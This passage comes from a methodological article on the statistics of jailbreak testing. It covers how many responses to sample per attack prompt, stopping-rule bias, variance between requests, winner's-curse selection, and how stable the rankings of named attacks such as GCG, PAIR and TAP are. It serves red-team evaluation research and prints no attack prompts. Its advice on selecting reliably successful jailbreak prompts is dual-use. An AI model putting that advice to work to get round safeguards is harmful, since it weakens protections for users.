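Picking the prompt that is probably better takes far fewer responses than demonstrating a difference. With ten responses each, the prompt with p = 0.6 comes out ahead of the one with p = 0.4 in 76% of tests, ties in 12% and falls behind in 13%. With 40 each, it comes out ahead in about 96%. Those odds may be good enough for choosing a prompt for the next experiment, but not for reporting in a paper that one prompt is better.

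The Bayesian approach of Bowyer and colleagues gives the probability that one option is better than another. If one prompt succeeds six times in ten and another four times in ten, the first has about an 80% probability of being better, assuming all success rates were equally likely beforehand.

No single K suits all these purposes. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, and more for a stricter standard, but this is for recovering a majority label, not for estimating p to within 5 points or separating two similar prompts. Even 1,560 responses per prompt would settle the comparison for only one request. Comparing attacks over many requests needs a different calculation.

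### Stopping at the first success

It is tempting to save money by sending a prompt until it works and then stopping. As Beyer and colleagues point out, some attacks do exactly this, while others test one final prompt once. If a tester stops at the first success and reports the share of successes, the result is one over the number of tries, N. That share is too high on average:

average of 1/N = Σ (1/N) × p(1−p)^(N−1) = p × ln(1/p) / (1−p)

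where the sum runs over N = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

If testing stops at the first success and p = 0.1, the average share of successes is 0.26, more than two and a half times the true value. One test in ten succeeds on the first try and gives a share of 100%. Those tests alone contribute 0.1 to the average, which already equals p, and the tests that stop later push it higher. The relative error is worse for rarer successes, with a p of 0.01 giving an average of 0.047. Limiting the number of tries reduces the error only slightly. If the tester gives up after ten failures and records a zero, the average for p = 0.1 is still 0.24.

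Repeating the whole procedure and averaging the shares would converge on the same wrong number. The simplest remedy is to choose K in advance and collect all K responses, regardless of the results along the way. If the tester stopped early as part of a search for a prompt, they should discard the responses from the search and collect K new ones to the prompt they found.

A tester can also let the results determine the sample size, provided the stopping rule and the estimate fit together. In inverse binomial sampling, the tester continues until a chosen number of successes, r, has occurred. The last response is always a success by design, so the tester leaves it out and estimates p as

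(r − 1) / (N − 1)

In *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling*, Mendo (2010) credits this estimate to a 1945 paper by Haldane. The estimate is unbiased when r is at least 2. When r is at least 3, its mean squared error is less than p²/(r − 2) for any p. With r = 27, for example, the root-mean-square error is below 20% of p.

This method suits rare successes because the test runs longer when p is small. With r = 27, it takes 54 responses on average at p = 0.5, 270 at p = 0.1 and 2,700 at p = 0.01. It would never end at p = 0, so the tester needs to set a maximum number of responses, K. If the test reaches K with fewer than r successes, the right estimate is the ordinary share S/K, which keeps the combined procedure unbiased. The formula breaks down at r = 1. The only unbiased estimate is then the verdict on the first response, which makes no use of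 later responses.

Another option is to keep sampling until the interval is narrow enough. *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2025) reviews rules of this kind, which fix the acceptable error and the confidence level before sampling starts. The simple interval is unsuitable here because its width is zero after two refusals, so the test would end at once. With the Wilson interval and a target of plus or minus 5 points, the test would take at least 35 responses if all were refusals and about 380 if half the attempts succeeded. The 95% confidence level is then only approximate, because the tester checks the interval repeatedly and stops when it happens to be narrow.

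Wu and Kawai contrast such rules with arbitrary stopping, where the experimenter looks at the results before deciding whether to continue. Arbitrary stopping can create false differences as well as biased estimates. Suppose two prompts have the same p, and a tester checks for a significant difference at five evenly spaced points, stopping as soon as one appears. The chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14%.

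Wu and Kawai cite the stopping rule principle, which is a reasonable objection to worrying about early stopping. It holds that the same data are the same evidence whatever rule ended the experiment. A failure followed by a success has probability p(1−p) whether the tester had planned two responses or stopped at the first success. On this view, stopping early is fine, and the mistake is treating 1/N as a good estimate. Even so, such tests would report an average of 0.26, and readers who see only the percentage cannot correct it. A tester who stops early should at least publish the number of tries.

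### Graded harm scores

Some judges give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no verdict, so that a vague answer counts for less than a complete one. The mean score over K responses then replaces the success share, and the sample variance replaces p(1−p):

SE = √(s²/K), where s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (K − 1)

Here xᵢ is the score of response i and x̄ is the mean. Miller gives this formula for scores on different questions, and it works the same way for repeated responses to one prompt.

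Suppose ten responses score 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The mean is 0.3, the sample variance is 0.094 and the standard error is 0.097. The yes-or-no formula would give a standard error of 0.145, which is about 50% larger. For a given mean, scores between 0 and 1 vary most when every score is either 0 or 1, so intermediate scores reduce the variance. Miller found this mistake in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which applied the yes-or-no formula to fractional scores and so tended to overstate the standard error.

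With fewer than about 30 responses, 1.96 is slightly too small because the variance is also an estimate. The t-distribution corrects for this. For ten responses, it replaces 1.96 with 2.26, so the interval in the example becomes 0.08 to 0.52.

The sample-size formula for comparing two prompts also works for scores, with the two score variances in place of p₁(1−p₁) and p₂(1−p₂). If both variances are 0.094, detecting a difference of 0.2 in the mean score takes about 37 responses per prompt, compared with about 90 for yes-or-no verdicts with success rates of 0.5 and 0.3. The reduction depends on how the scores are spread, and it disappears if the judge nearly always gives 0 or 1.

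Ten scores of zero cause the same problem as ten refusals, because the sample variance and the standard error are both zero. The zero-success bound still gives 95% confidence that at most 26% of responses would score above zero. Since no score can exceed 1, the mean is then at most 0.26.

Prompts with the same mean score can also have different values of p. A prompt that always gets a vague answer scored 0.3 has the same mean as one that gets a complete answer three times in ten and a refusal otherwise. The second is probably the more serious problem, so a tester who reports the mean should also report how often the score was high.

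## When two attacks are compared, are more responses or more requests better?

More requests are better whenever getting a response to a new request takes the same effort as getting another response to an old one. In jailbreak testing, a new request often takes more effort, because public test sets run out after a few hundred requests and some attacks need a long search to find a prompt for each one. Repeated responses can then be the better choice, up to a number that a short formula gives.

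### The two parts of the variance

Suppose a tester draws n requests at random from a large population of similar ones, builds one attack prompt for each, and collects K responses per prompt. Each request's score is the fraction of its K responses in which the attack succeeds.

By the law of total variance, the variance of a score is the variance of its expected value plus the average variance around that expected value. The expected value is p, so the first part is the between-request variance, Var(p). The second part is the mean of p(1−p)/K. Averaging over n independent requests divides both parts by n:

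variance of the averaged rate = [Var(p) + (mean of p(1−p)) / K] / n

More requests shrink both terms of the variance, but more responses per request shrink only the second. With n requests, even unlimited responses leave a variance of Var(p)/n.

In Miller's true-or-false example, with p spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Sampling two responses per question instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, sampling four cuts it by half, and sampling six cuts it by five ninths. No number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

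Most values of p in a jailbreak test are low, but how much repetition helps also depends on how much p varies between requests. Two attacks can both succeed 10% of the time on average. If one has p = 0.1 on every request, Var(p) is zero, and another response to an old request is as useful as a response to a new one. If the other always works on one request in ten and never on the rest, repeating a request adds nothing.

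Real attacks lie between these extremes, and a beta distribution is a convenient way to describe them. It has two parameters, a and b, and a mean of a/(a+b). Its two variances are:

Var(p) = ab / [(a+b)²(a+b+1)]

mean of p(1−p) = ab / [(a+b)(a+b+1)]

If the attack's success probability varies across requests according to a Beta(a, b) distribution, the average variance within requests is a+b times the variance between them. With K responses per request, the variance of the averaged rate is therefore 1 + (a+b)/K times its floor, which is the value it approaches as K grows and the number of requests stays fixed. Miller's uniform distribution is the case a = b = 1.

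Feng and colleagues use a = 0.4 and b = 4 in their simulations of jailbreak tests, which gives p a mean of 9%. About 30% of requests have p below 1%, and fewer than 2% have p above one half. The variance is 5.4 times its floor at K = 1, 1.9 times at K = 5 and 1.4 times at K = 10. For their test set of 159 requests, the standard error falls from 2.3 percentage points at K = 1 to 1.3 at K = 5 and 1.2 at K = 10, with a floor of 1.0. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few repetitions.

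They also fitted the two parameters to real results for three attacks on two models. The attacks were ADV-LLM, a model trained to write suffixes for the prompt, Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to rewrite requests, and a method that randomly alters letters. The last three columns follow from their fits:

| Attack and tested model | Mean p | a+b | Variance over floor, K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
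| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 27% | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| ADV-LLM, Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 2.1 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Altered letters, GPT-4.1-mini | 15% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Jailbreak-R1, GPT-4.1-mini | 20% | 4.9 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 6.2 | 7.2 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Altered letters, Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 15.1 | 16.1 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1 have fairly similar averages on GPT-4.1-mini, but repetition helps little with the first and a lot with the second. These figures probably overstate the benefit of repetition, because the attackers in this study generated a new prompt for each attempt. If a tester instead fixes one prompt per request, differences between prompts become differences between requests, which more responses can't remove, so the relevant a+b would be smaller.

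### What does a new request cost?

If the budget is a fixed number of responses, T = nK, and nothing else costs money, the variance becomes

[K × Var(p) + mean of p(1−p)] / T

For a fixed total number of responses, the standard error grows with K, the number of responses per request, so one response per request is best. With Feng and colleagues' simulation values and 1,000 responses in total, the standard error is 0.9 points for 1,000 requests answered once, 1.2 for 200 requests answered five times, and 1.5 for 100 requests answered ten times. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different kind of measurement.

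Now suppose each request also has a set-up cost, c, measured in responses. It covers writing the request and finding an attack prompt for it. The test costs n(c + K), so for a fixed budget the variance is proportional to

[Var(p) + (mean of p(1−p)) / K] × (c + K)

When we multiply this out, only two terms depend on K. One is K × Var(p), which rises with K, and the other is c × (mean of p(1−p)) / K, which falls. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

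best K = √(c(a+b))

With a+b = 4.4, the best K is about 21 for c = 100 and between 6 and 7 for c = 10. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same square-root rule for coding tests. K only needs to be roughly right. For c = 100, choosing 10 or 50 instead of 21 raises the variance by only about 10%, but choosing 1 nearly quadruples it.

A value of 100 for c is realistic for attacks that search for a prompt. The GCG search described earlier takes as much compute as about 510 responses of 500 tokens. In PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting the prompt for another. Beyer and colleagues count up to 60,000 runs of the model for this attack, which is equivalent to 120 such responses. If a+b were 4.4, the best K would be about 47 for GCG and 23 for PAIR. These figures are rough because judging adds to the compute for each response, and the prompts that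 these searches find may have a quite different spread of p. For an attack that fills in a template, c is close to zero as long as the test set still has unused requests.

Once the tester has used the whole set, c is the cost of writing and checking new harmful requests. A tester who needs results comparable with those in other papers can't add requests and can only increase K. Feng and colleagues therefore advise using every available request and spending the rest of the budget on more responses.

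Many papers don't use the whole set. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations that used as few as 40 or 50 requests, often because computing power was limited. They accept that a small set can reveal a large effect with little computing power, but they point out that if a paper uses its own private subset, other researchers have to rerun every earlier attack on it to make a fair comparison. They suggest that new test sets include a small standard subset for development, and that main results use the full set.

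There is another reason to collect at least two responses per request, even when new requests are free. With one response each, the tester can estimate the average success rate and its standard error, but can't tell how much of the variance comes from the responses. With K responses, and s for a request's share of successes, the estimates are:

within-prompt variance = mean of s(1−s) × K/(K−1)

between-request variance = variance of s − (within-prompt variance)/K

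The subtraction in the second line matters because scores from a few responses differ by chance even if every request has the same p. Wang tested such estimates on a mathematics test with five answers per question. Without the correction, they were still off by about 70% with 2,000 questions. Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating both variances from a pilot with two or three runs per problem. The tester can then decide whether more repetition is worthwhile.

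### Should every request get the same number of responses?

A tester who wants the average for a fixed set of requests can estimate it more precisely by sampling more responses to the requests whose results vary most. The standard rule, Neyman allocation, makes the number of responses proportional to the standard deviation of the verdict, √(p(1−p)). A request with p = 0.5 then gets 2.3 times as many responses as one with p = 0.05. Since nobody knows p beforehand, *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes a first round with equal numbers to estimate the standard deviations, and a second round with numbers based on those estimates.

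When successes are rare, this two-round method can make the model look safer than it is. A request with p = 0.05 has a 77% chance of producing five refusals in a first round of five. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so it gets no more responses and its score stays at zero. If the first round does contain a success, the request gets more responses, which tend to lower its score towards 0.05. The combined scores are therefore too low on average. The tester can avoid this by giving every request some responses in the second round and calculating the scores from that round alone.

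More elaborate schemes also choose which tasks to run. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divided a budget of 1,100 outputs between coding tasks and repeated runs. Their intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%.

The tester can also vary the wording of the prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied how to divide a budget between questions, prompt wordings and repeats on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the method added more questions first and added new wordings only after the questions ran out. The nearest equivalent in jailbreak testing is to rerun the attack's search and test a second prompt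 for the same request.

### Better on these requests, or on requests of this kind?

The analysis so far treats the requests as a sample from a larger population, which is right for claiming that one attack is better than another on requests of this kind. A tester may only want to claim that it is better on these particular requests, for example when a developer checks a fixed list of failures after an update. The choice of requests then adds no uncertainty, and the variance is only (mean of p(1−p)) / (nK).

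*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the same distinction for AI tests in general. It calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population "generalized accuracy".

Beyer and colleagues' interval of 41.7% to 58.3%, for 75 successes on 150 requests, is about new requests of the same kind. Suppose that p varies evenly from 0 to 1 and that the observed rate stays at 50% as the tester collects more responses. The approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, are:

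| Responses per request | On these 150 requests | On requests of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±6.5 | ±8.0 |
| 10 | ±2.1 | ±5.1 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±4.6 |

With ten responses per request, the tester knows the rate on these 150 requests fairly precisely, but the margin of error for similar requests shrinks by only about a third, to ±5.1 points. Testing 375 requests with one response each would give the same margin with a quarter of the 1,500 responses, if the tester can find 225 more suitable requests.

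A tester may run only part of a published set but want to describe the whole set. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the variance for this case. If the tester picks n of the N requests at random, the between-request term is multiplied by 1 − n/N. This factor is 0.69 for 50 of 159 requests and zero when the tester runs them all.

The wider claim also assumes that jailbreak requests are drawn at random from a defined population, which nobody does in practice. Zhou and colleagues make this point about their own coding problems, which were the most recent ones on a website. Beyer and colleagues describe common jailbreak sets as short, repetitive and entirely in English. The margin of ±5.1 points would cover another set built in the same way, but not long conversations or requests in other languages.

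### Why 1,500 responses are not 1,500 independent trials

Ten responses to an easy request mostly succeed together, so they carry less information about other requests than ten responses to ten different requests. If a tester collects ten responses to each of 150 requests and treats them as 1,500 independent trials, the margin at a 50% success rate is ±2.5 points. That is slightly too wide for a claim about those 150 requests, but only half as wide as it should be for a claim about requests of this kind in general.

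For requests of this kind, the pooled interval is too narrow by a factor of

√(1 + (K−1)/(1 + a + b))

With a+b = 4.4, the factor is 1.6 for ten responses per request and 4.4 for a hundred, so the error grows as the tester collects more responses per request.

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect with 16 models and 99 coding problems, running each problem five times per prompt. The pooled interval was typically about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking were too close to separate.

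The tester can avoid the mistake by averaging the K verdicts on each request and treating the n averages as the data. Their standard deviation divided by √n is the standard error for requests of this kind, and it already includes both sources of chance.

Requests can also be related to each other, for example when a set contains the same request in several languages. The sum of squared deviations then misses the tendency of related requests to succeed or fail together. Miller's clustered standard error adds the missing products:

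SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the overall average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different requests from the same group. On real tests with groups of related questions, the correction multiplied the standard error by 1.1 to 3. The correction could matter for jailbreak sets that contain many near-copies of one request.

### Comparing two attacks on the same requests

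If both attacks face the same requests, the tester should subtract their scores request by request and analyse the n differences. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n. With w for each attack's mean within-prompt variance, the variance of the average difference is

[Var(p_A − p_B) + (w_A + w_B)/K] / n

Pairing helps because a request that is easy for both attacks raises both scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared effect. In Miller's example, the success probabilities of two models each have a variance of 1/12, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Separate samples would give a between-question variance of 1/6 for the difference, but pairing halves it to 1/12. (Miller's paper gives 1/9, which is an arithmetic error.) Pairing doesn't change the within-question variance because the random draws for the two models are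 independent.

Pairing therefore makes repetition more valuable, since it reduces the between-request variance, which more responses can't reduce. If both attacks have the same a and b and their success probabilities have correlation r, the ratio of within-prompt to between-request variance rises from a+b to (a+b)/(1−r). With a+b = 4.4, r = 0.5 and c = 100, the best K rises from 21 to 30. But if new requests are free, the best K is still 1.

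Miller also gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. With 198 questions and the correct variance of 1/12, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers that difference from 12.9 points to 6.8. (Miller's own figures, based on 1/9, are 13.2 and 7.5.) By the same formula, about 707 questions answered once would do as well as 198 answered ten times, and would take 1,414 answers from the two models together instead of 3,960.

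For two attacks with a = 0.4, b = 4 and a correlation of 0.5 on 159 requests, the smallest detectable differences are:

- one response per request: 8.6 points
- five responses: 4.6 points
- ten responses: 3.8 points
- unlimited responses: 2.7 points

Since such attacks succeed only about 9% of the time, a test with one response per request would often miss even a doubling of the success rate. Five responses per request are enough to detect a 50% relative increase. The correlation is an assumption, and it could be lower for attacks that work differently, such as one that translates requests and one that puts them in a story.

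Readers can't make a paired comparison when a paper publishes only totals. Beyer and colleagues examined a published comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reading the approximate counts off a chart. Of 313 harmful requests, o1 correctly refused 274 and Sonnet 247, which is a significant difference. Of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, o1 responded correctly to 232 and Sonnet to 222, a difference that can't be distinguished from chance with an unpaired test. They conclude that these public test sets alone don't show that o1 is better on both kinds of request.

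A paired test might have settled the matter. The sign test uses only the requests on which the models differ, and divides the difference in wins by the square root of the total number of wins. On the harmless requests, o1 made 18 mistakes and Sonnet 28. If they shared no mistakes, the result is 10/√46, or 1.5, well short of the 1.96 needed for significance. If Sonnet also made all 18 of o1's mistakes, it is 10/√10, or 3.2. The difference would be significant if the models shared at least ten mistakes, but we can't tell from the totals how many they shared.

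Paired comparisons can still be unreliable on very small tests. Bowyer and colleagues simulated them on 3 to 100 questions and found that, when there were few questions, intervals based on the central limit theorem missed the true difference too often. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, did not solve the problem. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that models the correlation between the two sets of results. Using the Bayesian method on each set separately is simpler and still reasonable, but it usually gives a wider interval.

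### How large is each part in practice?

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models on many tests and found that most of the variance in paired comparisons usually came from the randomness of the answers, not the choice of questions. On a test of 500 mathematics problems, with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half the standard error from the randomness of the answers.

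Combining pairing with averaging can make much smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, two models near 50% accuracy must differ by about 11 points for significance in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Either pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Whether the questions or the answers contribute more variance depends on the temperature. On another coding test, the choice of questions contributed more at temperature 0.2 and the answers more at 0.8, while the total variance stayed about the same. Wang found that answers were the larger source mainly at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, which are closer to ordinary use.

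In Zhou and colleagues' results, unlimited repetition could narrow the median model's interval by only 14%, because the model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. This seems to favor more requests, but the 14% applies to the score of a single model, and they used a temperature of 0.3 where the models allowed it. Their median ratio of within-problem to between-problem variance was 0.34. In a paired comparison of two such models with a correlation of 0.9, the ratio would be 3.4, and most of the variance would come from the answers, as in Wang's results.

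Wang tests whether models give correct answers, mostly in mathematics and coding, and leaves open whether the findings hold for other kinds of test. Wang also compares models, whereas a jailbreak study often compares attacks on a single model. Wang suggests that the same questions are hard for different models because the models are trained on similar data with similar methods, but two attacks may have less in common.

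For many attacks, the conclusion holds even without that agreement. Even if two attacks succeed on opposite requests, the variance of the difference between their success probabilities can't exceed twice the sum of their separate variances. So if a+b is above 2 for both attacks, the responses contribute more variance than the choice of requests at K = 1, whatever the correlation. Feng and colleagues' fitted values of a+b were above 2 in nine of twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. If a tester has already used every request in a small set, a few more responses per request should therefore make the comparison considerably more precise, at least when each attempt uses a fresh prompt, as in Feng and colleagues' study.

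## Can averaging change which attack looks best?

Averaging over several responses per request can change which attack looks best if the attacks have similar success rates or if the tester picked the winner from many candidates. With one response per request, noise alone often puts two similar attacks in the wrong order. Picking the top scorer from many candidates also favors attacks that got lucky, so the highest scores are partly luck.

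### How often does noise reverse two attacks?

Suppose one attack has p = 0.55 on each of 50 requests and another has p = 0.50 on each. With one response per request, the worse attack gets more successes about 27% of the time, and the two tie about 7% of the time. If a coin flip settles ties, the worse attack ranks first about 31% of the time. With 20 responses per request, this falls to about 1%.

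For other cases, a normal approximation gives

chance of the wrong order ≈ Φ(−(p_A − p_B) × √(nK / [p_A(1−p_A) + p_B(1−p_B)]))

where A is the better attack and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In the example with K = 1, x is −0.05 × √(50/0.4975), or −0.50, and Φ(−0.50) is 0.31. On 50 requests, the chance of the wrong order is:

| Success probabilities | K = 1 | K = 5 | K = 10 | K = 20 |
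|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 and 0.50 | 42% | 33% | 26% | 19% |
| 0.55 and 0.50 | 31% | 13% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 16% | 1% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.10 and 0.05 | 17% | 2% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

These figures assume that the responses are independent, that one judge scores both attacks the same way, and that each attack has the same p on every request. The last assumption is the least realistic. Suppose each attack's p varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.14, independently of the other attack's, and the tester wants to know which attack is better on requests of this kind. With means of 0.55 and 0.50, the chance of ranking the attacks in the wrong order is still 31% at K = 1, but at K = 20 it is 8% instead of 1%. Even with unlimited responses, it would be 4%, because the result still depends on which requests were chosen. This chance is lower if the same requests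 are easy for both attacks.

Mistakes become more likely as the number of attacks grows. If one attack has p = 0.55 and seven others have p = 0.50, the best one comes first only about 29% of the time with one response to each of 50 requests, and 94% of the time with 20. Nguyen and colleagues ran a test of this size. On one of their models, a language-model judge put three of the attacks at 32%, 34% and 34%, and a single request is worth two points. (They also saw one attack go from 32 points behind another to 50 points ahead, but only after changing the number and arrangement of attempts.)

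The winner's score is also too high on average. If all eight attacks have p = 0.50, the highest of the eight scores will be about 60% with one response per request and about 52% with 20. A paper that reports only the winner would then make it look better than the other seven attacks, although all eight are equally effective.

### What happens to prompts that worked once?

The same problem is more severe when a tester chooses among individual prompts. Suppose a request has 100 candidate prompts, 90 weak (p = 0.1) and 10 strong (p = 0.8). If the tester sends each one once, about 9 weak prompts and 8 strong ones succeed. All 17 look like working jailbreaks, but if the tester sends them again, only about 43% succeed.

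Sending each candidate five times and keeping those with at least three successes works much better. About 10 prompts remain, and 92% of them are strong. The tester can save money by sending all the candidates once and then giving five fresh tries only to those that succeeded:

| Rule for keeping a prompt | Responses used | Prompts kept | Share that are strong | Success rate on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
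| 1 success in 1 | 100 | 17 | 47% | 43% |
| At least 3 successes in 5 | 500 | 10 | 92% | 75% |
| 1 in 1, then at least 3 in 5 fresh | 185 | 8 | 99% | 79% |

The two-step rule takes less compute than the five-response rule, but it keeps fewer of the strong prompts, between seven and eight on average compared with more than nine.

The fall from 100% to 43% is an example of regression to the mean. A prompt's first result depends partly on its p and partly on luck, and only p carries over to the next test. If m is the mean p of all the candidates, the expected success rate on retest is

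m + R × (observed share − m), where R = Var(p) / [Var(p) + (mean of p(1−p)) / K]

R is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between prompts. Here m is 0.17, Var(p) is 0.044 and the mean of p(1−p) is 0.097, so R is 0.31 with one response each. For a prompt that succeeded, the formula gives 0.17 + 0.31 × 0.83, or 43%. With five responses R is 0.69, and with 20 it is 0.90. (The formula is exact for K = 1 and for beta distributions, and approximate otherwise.)

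When strong prompts are rare, even a perfect score can greatly overstate a prompt's true success rate. Suppose the candidates' success probabilities follow the beta distribution that Feng and colleagues used in their simulations, with a = 0.4 and b = 4. Prompts that succeeded in their only try would then have an average success rate of 26%. The average would be 57% for prompts that succeeded in all of five tries and 72% for those that succeeded in all of ten.

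The retest has to use fresh responses because luck has already inflated the old results. If the tester sends the 17 prompts from the first example four more times and counts the original success, the average is 54% instead of 43%. If the tester chose an attack or a template because it did best on a set of requests, measuring how well it does on requests of that kind also takes new requests, since the old ones may have suited it by chance.

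Selection can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose one attack tries up to ten prompts per request, each with p = 0.1, and stops at the first success. It succeeds on 65% of requests. A template with p = 0.5, tested once per request, succeeds on 50%. If the tester then sends each attack's final prompts again, the first attack succeeds on 10% and the template still succeeds on 50%. The 65% may be the right figure for an attacker who needs only one success, but it doesn't measure how often each prompt works.

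### How large is the effect in real selections?

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this effect outside jailbreaking. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite its own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions or solving school mathematics problems. Each round produced four new versions, and the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher on a small set of test items. They also scored the instructions on 600 items not used for selection.

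The final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection items than on the 600 other items when there were 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher when there were 256. In the runs where Hu and Tang checked every rewrite, only 4 to 39% of those the program chose among after the first round were real improvements.

The noise here came largely from the choice of test items, and the program reused the same items in every round, so the numbers don't carry over directly to repeated responses. The remedy, which is to score again on fresh data, does carry over. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items, the estimated gain was right on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

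Using larger selection sets to measure candidates more precisely led to larger real gains on question classification but not on the mathematics problems. More precise measurement can't produce a large gain if no candidate is much better than the rest.

Monteuuis and colleagues tested stricter selection on actual jailbreaks by making the attack's search accept a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts in a row, instead of one. The share of prompts that then passed a separate test of ten verdicts rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. This resembles the example with 100 candidates, although some of the prompts that failed may have been accepted because of randomness in the judge rather than in the model.

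### Does an attack's search find better prompts?

Some attacks revise their prompt step by step, so the final prompt should be better than the first. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) checked whether it was for AutoDAN, BEAST, GCG, REINFORCE-GCG and PAIR in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They used the first 100 requests of HarmBench and four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, two of which had extra protection against jailbreaks.

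They ran each attack as usual and saved every intermediate prompt. They then sampled new responses to the saved prompts at a temperature of 0.7, and an automatic judge scored each response for harm from 0 to 1. They compared the prompts from each step with the first prompt, counting a request as a success if at least one of 50 responses scored above 0.5.

Most of the searches barely improved on their first prompt. Only GCG improved consistently, and PAIR did to a lesser extent. AutoDAN found better prompts for one of the four models, and BEAST did for another. AutoDAN had little room to improve against two of the models, because its handwritten starting prompts already worked well on them.

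Measuring success within 50 responses can hide progress. A prompt with p = 0.1 succeeds at least once in 50 tries 99.5% of the time, so a search that raised p from 0.1 to 0.5 would hardly change the result. But the results for single responses were similar, so this effect can't be the main reason most searches showed so little progress.

GCG is an example of a real improvement. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate with one response rose from 22% after 5 steps to 37% after 250. On Gemma 3 1B it rose from 11% to 20%, and on the two protected models it never exceeded 4%. Most of the gain came from fewer refusals. When the model complied, its answers were about as likely to be seriously harmful at the end of the search as at the start, except on one of the protected models.

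The evidence on two other attacks, PAIR and REINFORCE-GCG, is less clear. PAIR's prompts improved by the main measure, but Beyer and colleagues report that its search did not meaningfully change the share of refusals. They don't list REINFORCE-GCG among the attacks that improved consistently, but refusals fell during its runs much as they did with GCG.

A standard test can easily miss that an attack's prompts aren't improving. In this study, PAIR took up to 20 steps and sampled one response at each. If p stayed at 0.1 throughout, there would still be an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 steps. A tester who counts any success during the search would then conclude that the revisions worked. Testing the first and last prompts with the same number of fresh responses distinguishes real improvement from the effect of having 20 chances.

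On each of the four models, the five attacks ranked in the same order with one response as with 50, apart from ties. On the two unprotected models, neighbouring attacks were 5 to 34 points apart with one response, so most of the gaps were wide enough that some noise would not change the order.

### Does a stricter test change the order?

Monteuuis and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks was stable, and concluded that attacks can be compared safely regardless of the number of verdicts. They compared a single verdict per prompt with their all-k rule applied to ten verdicts. The stricter rule lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR fell from 96% to 80%, but it stayed ahead of TAP, a related attack that explores several lines of revision. TAP stayed ahead of Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a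 request. The order also held when they changed the model's temperature or the attack's random seed.

This is some evidence against the worry that noise makes rankings worthless, but it is weaker than it looks. The results section describes a set of only 10 prompts. An appendix gives 1,000, but almost all of the reported changes are even numbers of percentage points, which is what 10 prompts and five seeds, or 50 results per attack, would produce. The opening example also had 50 results per attack, and attacks five points apart swapped places 31% of the time. The 50 results here also come from only 10 prompts, so the ranking is convincing only if the gaps are large.

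The ten-verdict rule also requires all ten verdicts to be successes instead of averaging them. A prompt with success probability p passes with probability p¹⁰, which is 90% for p = 0.99 but only 35% for p = 0.9, so a large drop from the one-verdict rate is normal even for a very effective prompt. Monteuuis and colleagues call the one-verdict rate biased upward. It does overestimate how many prompts work every time, but it is a noisy, unbiased estimate of the mean of p if the response is freshly sampled.

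The choice of rule can even reverse a ranking that averaging would leave unchanged. Suppose one attack has p = 0.9 on every request, and another always works on 60% of requests and never on the rest. The first attack leads by 90% to 60% on the averaged rate but trails by 35% to 60% under the ten-verdict rule. Both rankings are correct because the averaged rate and the ten-verdict rule measure different things.

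Finally, the drop disappeared when the judge ran at temperature zero. The success rate was the same for ten verdicts as for one in every combination, and the paper attributes the whole decline to randomness in the judge. If the model had written a new response for each verdict, some prompts would almost certainly have failed at least once even with a consistent judge, so the ten verdicts appear to be repeated judgments of the same response. If so, the experiment shows that noise from the judge did not change the order, but it provides little evidence about the effect of noise from the model.

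### What if a paper reports only its best configuration?

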